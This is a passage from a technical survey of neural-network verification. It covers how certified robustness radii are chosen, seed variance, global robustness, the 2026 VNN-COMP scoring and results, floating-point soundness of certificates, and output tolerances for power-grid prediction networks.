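Training for robustness makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. Ordinary training can produce networks that get fewer than 5% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. The normal-width network trained for 2/255 gets 16% of unaltered images wrong, and the one trained for 8/255 gets 43% wrong. Anyone whose images never change by more than 2/255 would be much better off with the network trained for 2/255, so a larger ε is not automatically the more cautious choice.

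Certified accuracy counts unanswered cases as failures, although some of those images may be robust. The true share of robust images is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the normal-width network at 2/255, and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may be more robust even though its certified accuracy is lower. Across these four networks and two others for a different data set, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time, using about 35 days of computing in total.

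Other kinds of network do better at 8/255, where *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art. These methods limit how much the outputs can change for a given change in the input, so a large enough margin at the original image guarantees robustness around it.

### The effect of the training seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then tried to verify each network on the same 100 test images. At ε = 0.007, they certified 54.3% of the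 images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points.

Le and Cao also looked at eleven papers that reported improvements in certified robustness, and concluded that many of the improvements are unconvincing. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

That goes a little further than their evidence, because they trained their networks in the ordinary way, and certified training may well reduce the variation between seeds. The variation also depends on the radius. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so around 0.007 a small difference between two networks can change the result for many images. On photographs of the surface of Mars, where the decline was more gradual, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points, which is still larger than any of the eleven improvements. A paper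 that compares two training methods with one seed each therefore gives little evidence about which is better.

The variation does not weaken a proof about a particular network, since the proof concerns its final weights. A developer could train ten networks and keep the one with the most certified images, but its score on those test images will tend to be too high because they were used to choose it. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half to see whether the same networks did well on both halves. The same networks did well on both halves of the MNIST images, but the correlation was weak on the Mars images.

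### Where 2/255 and 8/255 came from

Neither radius seems to have come from an application. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to resist changes of up to 8 steps, and by 2018 researchers working on certified training were reporting results at both 2/255 and 8/255. Later papers, including the one by Melis and colleagues, followed earlier work in using the same values. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, write that, as far as they know, researchers have chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each data set. Their paper is about decision trees, but the remark also fits image classifiers.

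A shared convention lets researchers compare training methods on the same problem, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. The guarantee covers a slight brightening of the whole picture, but not the much larger change when the sun comes out. It also doesn't cover moving the picture sideways by one pixel, which can change the values along a sharp edge by 100/255 or more. It does cover an enormous number of finely tuned noise patterns that no camera is likely to produce, which is sensible if the concern is an attacker who can alter the image file.

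One way to avoid fixing ε in advance is to find the largest radius that a verifier can certify for each image. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, do this by binary search, trying a larger radius after a proof of robustness and a smaller one after a counterexample. They ran the search on 1,000 MNIST digits and a small network, aiming to find each radius to within 0.001. Their verifier reached this precision within the time limit for 160 digits, or 185 when it reused information from larger radii. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* takes a coarser approach, checking a fixed list of radii from 0 to 16/255 and reporting the largest one certified for each image.

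Results of this kind are more informative than a single percentage, but someone still has to decide how large a radius is large enough.

### Basing the radius on something

Gerlach and colleagues set the radius ε at the size of disturbance that lets an attacker change the answer on 10% of the test cases the model originally got right. For a model that is 90% accurate, accuracy under attack at this radius is 81%. They keep the percentage low because larger changes are easier to detect. The method is systematic and easy to repeat, but the result depends on the model under attack. On their larger data sets, deeper trees were easier to fool and gave a smaller ε. If the radius came from a fragile model, later models would therefore only have to withstand small disturbances, even if they met larger ones in use.

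The choice of ε could also be based on the limits of human perception. People usually defend a small ε informally by saying that a person would not notice the change, so the right answer must be the same. But whether people notice a change depends on its pattern as well as its size. Brightening a whole photograph by eight steps is hard to see, while moving neighboring pixels up and down by eight steps can produce visible grain in a clear sky. It is also unclear why visibility should matter when nobody is watching the camera feed, since a driving system has to cope with visible changes such as fog too.

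When a disturbance has a physical cause, engineers can measure that cause and use the result to choose ε. Suppose a camera photographs the same still scene many times, and each pixel value varies independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For all 3,072 values to stay within ε in 99% of photographs, ε has to be about 4.65σ. A radius of 2/255 would then be enough only if σ were below about 0.43 steps on the 0–255 scale, and 8/255 only if it were below about 1.7. Other people can check a choice of ε made this way, but it may be stricter than the application needs. The guarantee would cover the worst pattern of changes within that radius, which random noise might almost never produce, so a limit on the probability of failure could be enough.

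Ladner and colleagues describe MetaRoom, a benchmark that defines the disturbance in physical units. Its networks recognize objects in a room, and its properties allow the camera to move along one axis or rotate around another, for example by 0.00001 meters or 0.00025 degrees. That movement is a small fraction of the width of a human hair, and any real robot will shake its camera far more. The benchmark also converts the movement into a separate range for each of 5,376 pixel values, so the verifier has to cover combinations of values that no camera position could produce. This makes the proof harder than it would be for the camera movements alone.

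Another benchmark builds the disturbance into the network. A second network, trained to distort images, takes a digit and a few numbers that describe how slanted it should be, and passes the slanted digit to the classifier. The verifier varies those numbers instead of the pixels. This covers more realistic changes, but the value of the guarantee depends on how accurately the second network slants digits.

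An example from outside image recognition shows that people who know the equipment can help choose both the disturbances and their maximum strength. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) verified two small networks that look for faults in the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. Domain experts helped choose the disturbances, which included random noise, missing data and the slow drift of a failing sensor. For most of them, the team tested strengths up to a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, where the disturbance is about 1.8% of the signal in amplitude. They set that limit partly on the experts' advice and partly because the classifier always lost its robustness under stronger disturbances.

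Because the team could not carry the disturbances through the data processing before the networks, they disturbed each recording ten times, processed the results, and proved robustness for everything between the lowest and highest values they obtained. Using 100 repetitions instead of ten widened this range by only about 2%. The proof is exact for the networks, but because the range comes from sampling, some physically disturbed recordings could still fall outside it.

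The international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023), whose second part (24029-2) covers formal methods, also connects robustness to the conditions of use. It requires developers to describe the network's domain by clearly defined attributes. For a face detector, these might include the size of the face in pixels, the angle of view and how much of the face is visible. Developers should put bounds on the attributes and train on data that represent the inputs the network will receive in use.

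Proving that a network still performs well with noisy inputs also requires stating a *stability property*. This can be a yes/no question about whether the output varies by less than a threshold, or an open question about the largest region in which the output stays the same. In one example from the standard, a picture of a car must still be classified as a car under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 answers a yes/no stability question, but it doesn't include the domain description that would explain why 8/255 is the right radius.

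### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

Even with a well-chosen radius, a counterexample does not always show a mistake by the network. A badly written 0 may look a bit like a 6, and a small change can make 6 the more natural reading. The verifier still reports a violation because the network's answer changed, though a person might accept either answer.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often a human expert would accept the label a network gives a counterexample. They replaced the expert with a panel of nine other classifiers for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel chose. They report that 6.9% of the counterexamples for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10 were acceptable by this test. Those rates match the first network in each group, but the combined counts for all the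 networks give 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

When the team checked the first network in each group by eye, they found that the panel had missed many acceptable answers and wrongly accepted a few. After correction, 79 of 695 counterexamples were acceptable for MNIST (about 11%) and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10 (about 6%).

Afzal and colleagues propose relaxing the property so that the network may give any label the panel considers plausible for the original image. With this change, the verifier proved the first network robust on 307 MNIST images, up from 294, but still found counterexamples for 682 others. The objection is correct, but it explains only a small part of these networks' failures. The relaxed property also allows the network's label to change from 7 to 1 whenever the panel finds both plausible, which could be serious if the digit is part of a drug dose.

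Longuet and colleagues relaxed their property based on the consequences of an error. Their networks assign each fault one of three levels of urgency, and many counterexamples only changed that level. When the team counted only errors about whether a fault was present, the networks were considerably more robust. This kind of exception is easier to defend, since an operator can say which confusions matter without looking at every image.

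### Robustness for every input above a cut-off

Local guarantees cover only the neighborhoods of the images checked. A global guarantee would cover every pair of nearby inputs, but it cannot simply require each pair to get the same answer. If a network's answer ever changes as the input varies continuously, two inputs on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the model's score to leave out inputs near a boundary, since these usually have low scores. In the *asymmetric* version of the property, if an input scores above a cut-off τ, every input within ε of it must get the same class. The *symmetric* version is weaker because it requires this only when both inputs score above τ. If a change within ε switches the predicted class from dog, with a score of 0.95,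 to cat, with a score of 0.6, the asymmetric version fails at τ = 0.8 but the symmetric one does not. The symmetric version makes sense if the system rejects answers with scores below 0.8 or sends them to a person.

A classifier with one input x and outputs x and 0 shows the difference between the symmetric and asymmetric properties. It picks class 1 when x is positive and class 2 when x is negative, and its score exceeds 0.75 when |x| is greater than ln 3, or about 1.1. Two high-scoring inputs in different classes are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric property holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails for the same ε, because x = 1.1 scores just above 0.75 in class 1, while x = −0.4 is only 1.5 away and belongs to class 2.

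To check these properties, Athavale and colleagues track two runs of the network together and bound the difference between them, which gives much tighter results than bounding each run separately. Earlier work had handled networks with at most 15 ReLU neurons. The new tool proved properties of an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons and a 500-neuron network that recognizes activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings. Each check had a two-hour limit.

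| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | no answer in time | proved in 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved in 6,742 s | proved in 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.9 | no answer in time | proved in 11 s |
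| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved in 2.5 s | proved in 7.2 s |

The ACAS Xu result, though called global, covers only about one part in 5,000 of the training range. This is the same block of inputs as in property 1 of the previous section, with a distant and much slower intruder. The activity-recognition proof covers the whole range of normalized inputs. A global proof would be much harder for color photographs, which have 3,072 inputs even at CIFAR-10's size and involve far larger networks. Most of the input range would also be meaningless static, on which nobody needs the classifier to be consistent.

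The cut-off needs as much justification as the radius. Raising τ makes the proof easier because it removes inputs from consideration, but it leaves more answers without a guarantee. If τ is so high that no input scores above it, the property is true but guarantees nothing. In the one-input example, dividing both outputs by 10 can have the same effect. It would not change any decision, but x would then have to be about 11 away from zero to score above 0.75. If x ranges only from −10 to 10, no input reaches the cut-off, and both versions of the property are true for every ε. A global guarantee is therefore hard to judge unless the developer also reports what share of real inputs score above τ.

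## The 2026 verification competition: rounding error and borderline counterexamples

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation, so it runs a slightly different function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives two examples. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Double precision gives the right answer, 1, but it returns 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ unless the program subtracts before adding the 1.

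The output therefore depends on the order in which a program adds numbers, which often varies. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that parallel processors can add the same numbers in different orders, and that the software running a network may choose among several algorithms for a layer or merge layers to save time. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not record the order, so even two runs of the same file on one machine can give slightly different outputs.

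Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they hold for every output the deployed program might produce. Running the verifier itself in exact arithmetic makes it theoretically sound but not practically sound.

### Counterexamples that only just miss

These differences are usually tiny, so they matter mostly when an output is very close to a limit. The organizers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that began in 2020, need a rule for such cases. A tool that claims a property is false must submit a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network.

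According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions let a counterexample break the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. This allowed for rounding error, but it also changed the problem, since a property can be true in the stated region and false in a slightly larger one.

The two-neuron network from the section on collision avoidance illustrates this. With x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1, the maximum of z₁ + z₂ is exactly 2. Suppose the property requires the sum to stay below 2.00005. The property holds, and one tool proves it. We assume that the earlier tolerance was 0.0001 on every constraint. Other tools submit the following counterexamples.

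| Submitted input (x₁, x₂) | z₁ + z₂ | Earlier rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00003, 0) | 2.00006 | accepted, because x₁ is only 0.00003 too large | incorrect |
| (1, 0) | 2 | accepted, because the sum is only 0.00005 too small | full points, but does not refute the proof |
| (0.9999, 0) | 1.9998 | incorrect | incorrect |

Under the earlier rule, the proof and the first two counterexamples could all count as correct. The 2026 rule allows a counterexample to miss by up to 0.0001 on the outputs but not on the inputs, and only a counterexample with no miss can make another tool lose its points. In the second row, two tools that contradict each other both earn full points.

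The organizers kept a tolerance on the outputs because rounding can also hide a real counterexample. They run every check with the same version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the verdicts reproducible, but they acknowledge that other software could still give a different verdict in a borderline case.

The competition's tolerance of 0.0001 has no stated derivation, and its effect depends on the size of a network's outputs. Single-precision numbers just above 1,024 are about 0.00012 apart, so for outputs of that size the tolerance is smaller than one rounding step. If another network's outputs differ by only 0.001, the tolerance is a tenth of that difference. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check that someone else ran a network correctly, sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation. It combines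 error bounds from the IEEE 754 floating-point standard with percentiles of measured errors. A similar method would give the competition a tolerance that people could check, though it would take more work to maintain.

### Writing the property down

The competition distributes its properties in a language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. Version 1.0 could describe only one network with one input and one output. It also had no official grammar, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools ended up reading incompatible variants of it.

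People worked around the limits by changing the networks. For an aircraft taxiing benchmark, for example, one team wanted an output limit that depended on the input, so they added connections that copied the inputs to the outputs. To state properties that compare two runs, people had to merge two copies of a network into one file. Roy and colleagues object that a tool then cannot reuse results from one copy for the other, and that the verified file is no longer the one in use.

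Version 2.0 can describe several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network. The monotonicity property from the first section said that if x₁ rises and x₂ stays put, y₁ never falls. In version 2.0 it looks like this, after a line giving the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
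  (declare-output W real [2]))
(assert (>= V[0] X[0]))
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))
(assert (< W[0] Y[0]))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is x₁ in the first run and V[0] is x₁ in the second. The last three lines require x₁ to be at least as large in the second run as in the first, x₂ to be the same, and y₁ to be smaller. If no pair of inputs meets these conditions, the property is true.

The word "real" is also new. An author who writes it lets the tool treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that the result may be wrong for the program that actually runs. An author who wants a guarantee about single-precision arithmetic writes "float32" instead. Many tools had always reasoned about real numbers, but authors had no way to specify in version 1.0 files whether that was acceptable.

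Roy and colleagues defined the language in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its rules are consistent. But ONNX, the format of the network file, has no formal definition, so the meaning of a "float32" query is not fully settled. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without mathematics. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

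### Results and wrong answers

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, gained none for "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100.

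| Place | Tool | Score | Problems solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
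| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, and Vibecheck on 15. α,β-CROWN also won a smaller extended track, with Vibecheck second again. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a standard attack and then bound propagation, solved 46% of the problems, so many of them are no longer hard.

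Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from plain-language instructions. It combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older tool that came eleventh. Vibecheck's lack of wrong answers is impressive, but the organizers could directly check only its 1,161 counterexamples. For its 1,947 proofs, "no wrong answers" means that nobody submitted a counterexample.

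A team can gain points on average by guessing. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is 10p − 150(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 93.75%. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time therefore scores better by answering than by saying "unknown", although that error rate is far too high for a proof. A benchmark's score also cannot fall below zero, so once a tool has lost all its points there, further mistakes do not lower its score. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 mistakes on a benchmark about classifying sentences and the other eight on one designed to expose wrong answers. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have finished third.

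The error counts are also a poor measure of how often tools prove false properties. They include invalid and missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's author attributes its errors to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. SobolBox has only two recorded errors, although its method can't prove a property. It samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its author calls these answers unsound.

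One benchmark asks tools to prove the robustness of two vision transformers, image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as language models. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and α,β-CROWN for 123. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. It was hard to tell which from the competition, because the benchmark's makers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

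### When rounding breaks a certificate

Cordeiro and colleagues cite two earlier demonstrations that rounding can invalidate a proof. One group searched for inputs on which the running program breaks a property that a verifier had proved for real-number arithmetic. Another built networks with hidden behavior that a verifier misses if it ignores rounding. Szász and colleagues went further by using networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic. Such networks could mislead every verifier they tested.

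Those networks were built to deceive. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also looked at ordinary ones. He studied a Lipschitz-based certifier, which calculates a limit L on how fast the margin can change with the input. It certifies an image if

margin > L × ε.

Other researchers had formally verified this certifier, and it does its own calculations exactly, but it assumes that the network does too. Because L usually overstates how fast the margin changes, the check has some slack, which might have been enough to absorb the rounding. Murray showed that it isn't always enough. On three image classifiers, he found certified inputs whose class changed within the certified radius, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people normally use for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, he found no false certificate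 for any test image. (These radii measure the total change to an image, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.)

Murray then altered the weights of the networks to make the rounding errors much larger. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, he found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. The share of false certificates was higher for the other two networks, at 2.5% and 7.9%. These are minimum figures, because the search could have missed some false certificates.

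Rounding therefore looks like a small problem for a developer checking a normally trained network of this size at the usual radii. It is more serious for someone who receives a network from a stranger, because the certifier cannot detect whether its rounding errors are tiny or huge.

Murray's solution is to require more slack:

margin > L × ε + D,

where D accounts for the most that rounding could distort the margin, at the original image and at every other input within the radius. Suppose the margin is 1, L is 3 and ε is 0.3. The original check passes, since 1 is greater than 0.9. The new one still passes if D is 0.02, but fails if D is 0.2. It rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It also cost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where he could recover most of the loss by measuring the rounding errors more precisely before deployment.

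Murray used AI tools throughout this work, including to write the formal proofs. The proof assistant Rocq checks those proofs, so their correctness does not depend on trusting the AI, but people still have to read the definitions and assumptions. The certifier he ran in the experiments is a separate Python program that has no formal proof.

PyRAT's developers also claim floating-point soundness, but in 2026 they limited the claim to CPUs. They ran PyRAT in the competition on a machine with a GPU, so it is unclear how many of its results the claim covers.

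A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs, using tools made for conventional software, which can analyze floating-point arithmetic and other details of the program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) examines this approach. Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing tools handle the size and complexity of neural network code poorly. Converting a network to integer arithmetic removes the dependence on the order of additions, but the converted network is a new function and needs its own proof.

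### Checking the verifier

Verifiers can have ordinary bugs too, and testing them on problems with known answers can reveal these bugs. The SAT ReLU benchmark starts with 100 random logic puzzles, half of which have a solution, and turns each into a network that has a counterexample only if the puzzle has a solution. All 14 of SuperSimple's wrong answers came from this benchmark.

SoundnessBench instead plants counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer in the regular track on one of the benchmark's 60 problems, and Vibecheck beat it there as a result. Tests like these can show that a verifier is faulty, but passing them doesn't prove that it is sound.

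A verifier can also produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. Suppose we want to show that z₁ + z₂ never reaches 2.1 in the two-neuron network. When both neurons are on, the sum is 2x₁, so a counterexample would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.1 and x₁ ≤ 1. The verifier supplies the multiplier 2. The checker multiplies the second inequality by 2 to get 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The full proof lists multipliers for each on/off case, and the checker also confirms that no case is missing.

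The verifier Marabou can produce such proofs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check as well. Another checker uses exact arithmetic but is slower. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a long-term goal. With proofs, the organizers could check ACT's 200 answers without finding a counterexample. The proofs would still be about real numbers, so a guarantee for the program that runs would also need a bound on its rounding errors, like Murray's.

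## Power-grid prediction: how large an output error is acceptable

Unlike a classifier, which is either right or wrong, a network that predicts a quantity is nearly always slightly off, so a guarantee for it needs an output tolerance δ, the largest error that still counts as correct. In a power grid, errors are in megawatts and volts, so we can compare δ with physical limits.

### Predicting generator settings from demand

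Grid operators regularly decide how much each power station should generate. *AC optimal power flow* is the problem of finding the cheapest settings that meet demand without breaking any physical limit. The alternating-current equations are nonlinear, so the problem is slow to solve, especially when an operator wants to examine thousands of possible situations. A neural network trained on solved examples can predict the settings directly from demand.

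Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained two kinds of network on test grids with 57 to 793 buses. (A bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect.) The first kind predicts the generators' power and voltage, and a conventional program then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. This was 40 to 140 times faster than the full optimization. The second kind predicts the voltage at every bus, and the rest follows by simple algebra. This was about 7,000 to 60,000 times faster. Both kinds produced solutions with costs within about 4% of the full optimization's.

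### Four limits and one number

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark for this task, called ml4acopf, with nine networks and 69 problems. Ladner and colleagues list the four kinds of property it checks:

- **Power balance.** The power supplied at each bus, minus the power used there, equals the power flowing out along its lines.
- **Line limits.** No line carries more power than it can take without overheating.
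- **Generator limits.** Each generator's active and reactive power stay within its range. (Active power does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth, and affects the voltage.)
- **Voltage limits.** The voltage at each bus stays within its range.

Power balance is an equation, and a predicted state will almost never satisfy it exactly, so δ has to be above zero. The other three properties are ranges, which a network could satisfy with δ = 0.

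For a quantity c that must stay between c_min and c_max, the violation at an input x is

v(x) = max(0, c(x) − c_max, c_min − c(x)).

The *worst-case violation* ν is the largest value of v(x) over all allowed demands, and the property holds if ν ≤ δ. Suppose demand d ranges from 60 to 100 MW, a network sets a generator to 1.2d − 16 MW, and the generator's maximum is 100 MW. At d = 100 MW, the network sets the generator to 104 MW, so ν is 4 MW. The property therefore holds if δ is 5 MW but not if δ is 3 MW.

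A verifier checks whether a given bound holds, so Giraud and colleagues find ν by binary search. For example, starting from a range of 0 to 40 MW, the program could prove that the violation is always at most 20 MW, then 10, then 5. At 2.5 MW it could find a counterexample with a violation of 4 MW, which would narrow the range to 4 to 5 MW. If the verifier runs out of time on a value, the program treats that value as too low and tries a higher one. A timeout at 10 MW would therefore produce a final answer just above 10 MW, which is still a valid upper bound on the violation but more than twice the true maximum.

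### A threshold tuned against a simple attack

Each problem in AI4OPT's *ml4acopf benchmark* (2023), from a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts from a pattern of demand that has a valid solution and lets the demand vary around it. The documentation describes this variation as a percentage change plus random noise, and calls the sizes of both "self-defined values". Its example of a power-balance threshold is 1% of the demand at each bus or 0.001, whichever is larger.

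The benchmark's makers adjusted the disturbance and the threshold until a simple version of projected gradient descent found no counterexample. Projected gradient descent is a standard attack that changes the input step by step to make the violation larger. This choice is sensible for a competition, because a problem that a basic attack can settle is a poor test of a verifier.

Raising the threshold until an attack finds no violations would be a bad way to set a safety limit, because the result depends on the network and the attack. If a poor network exceeds its line limits by 30%, the attack will keep finding violations until the threshold is above 30%, and a verifier might then prove the property. A much safer network that never exceeds them by more than 2% could still fail under a threshold of 1%. A weak attack can also leave the threshold below the true worst case, so a network can fail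 a limit that has no physical basis.

### What a grid can tolerate

Engineers usually give voltages *per unit*, as a fraction of the nominal value. Under European Union rules, transmission operators in continental Europe should aim to keep voltages on 300–400 kV networks between 0.90 and 1.05 per unit in normal operation. This range is 0.15 wide, so a δ of 0.01 is small by comparison, while a δ of 0.2 exceeds the whole range and would make the limit meaningless.

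Giraud and colleagues follow earlier research in accepting a mismatch between supply and demand of up to 1% of the grid's total demand. On their 793-bus grid, which has a nominal demand of 13,218 MW, that is 132 MW. Whether this is acceptable depends on the reserves available to correct it. Operators in continental Europe keep fast reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, about the output of two very large nuclear reactors. If demand were 300,000 MW, a 1% prediction error would also be 3,000 MW and could use up that reserve.

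A limit on the mismatch across the whole grid is also much weaker than the benchmark's limit of 1% at each bus. If a network's prediction gives one town 20 MW too much and another 20 MW too little, the total mismatch is zero. Giraud and colleagues recognize this problem and report both the total mismatch and the mismatch at each bus. They write that the overall balance stays within 1%, but their results for one network on the 793-bus grid show average total mismatches of 1.3% for active power and 2.5% for reactive power. At individual buses, the averages are 15% and 28%.

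Small voltage errors can also cause large errors in current. A line's current depends on the voltage difference between its ends, and on some lines a tiny difference produces a very large current. Giraud and colleagues give an example in which a voltage error of 0.01 per unit causes a current error of about 50 per unit. A tolerance that looks strict for the network's direct outputs can therefore be far too loose for the quantities calculated from them.

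### Worst-case bounds for larger grids

In an early study, *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues calculated exact worst-case violations and found that they could be substantial. In 18 of 35 evaluations, the worst generator violation was at the slack generator, which has to make up any difference between predicted generation and demand.

Giraud and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the upper bound on each violation, which is a form of certified training. The table shows their results for the networks that were trained with this penalty and predict every voltage. In these test grids, one unit of power is 100 MW.

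| Test grid | Generator power: largest violation in 5,000 tests | Proved upper bound | Voltage: largest violation in 5,000 tests | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 30 MW | 73 MW | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 148 MW | 232 MW | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 370 MW | 1,720 MW | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 76 MW | 466 MW | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the bound. When Giraud and colleagues say they "successfully verify all operational constraints", they mean that they bounded every violation, and most of the bounds are well above zero. The voltage bound of 0.35 is more than twice the width of the European range, and they acknowledge that it may be too high for widespread use. On the 57-bus grid, however, the penalized network's line-limit bound is zero, which proves that its predicted voltages never imply an overloaded line.

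Without the penalty, the bound on generator power for the 793-bus grid was 382,000 MW, about 29 times the grid's nominal demand. That number mostly reflects how loose the bounds were. The penalty reduced the bound to 466 MW, but the largest violation in testing barely changed (75 MW before and 76 MW after), and the largest voltage violation rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The penalty clearly made the network easier to verify, but there is little sign in the tests that it made the network safer.

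The bounds also depend on which demands the proofs cover. The proofs let each customer's demand vary independently between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, whereas demands in the training and test data tended to rise and fall together, so some of the worst cases may be combinations that rarely occur. Testing, on the other hand, can miss rare violations. The networks that predict generator settings had no generator-power violations in 5,000 tests on the 793-bus grid, which supports a failure rate below 0.06% at 95% confidence for demands drawn from the same distribution, but the best proved bound for these networks was 411 MW.

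Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model of AC power*, searched directly for bad inputs to a different network, which calculates the state of a 14-bus grid. The search found errors of up to 3.4 per unit in reactive power and 0.08 in voltage. Changing a training example by as little as 0.04 per unit was enough to meet the search's conditions for a bad prediction. The network actually makes these errors, whereas a large upper bound may only mean that the verifier ran out of time.

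Giraud and colleagues consider generator violations less serious than voltage and line violations because an operator can cap each generator at its limit. But the missing power must then come from elsewhere, and the new flows may overload a line. A proof for the original settings would not cover the capped settings.

An operator could also check each answer before using it, since calculating the violations takes far less time than solving the full problem. If a violation exceeded δ, the operator could return to the conventional solver. A proof in advance would then matter mainly where there is no time to check and re-solve, or where so many answers fail that the network saves little work.

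### The network's own error as the tolerance

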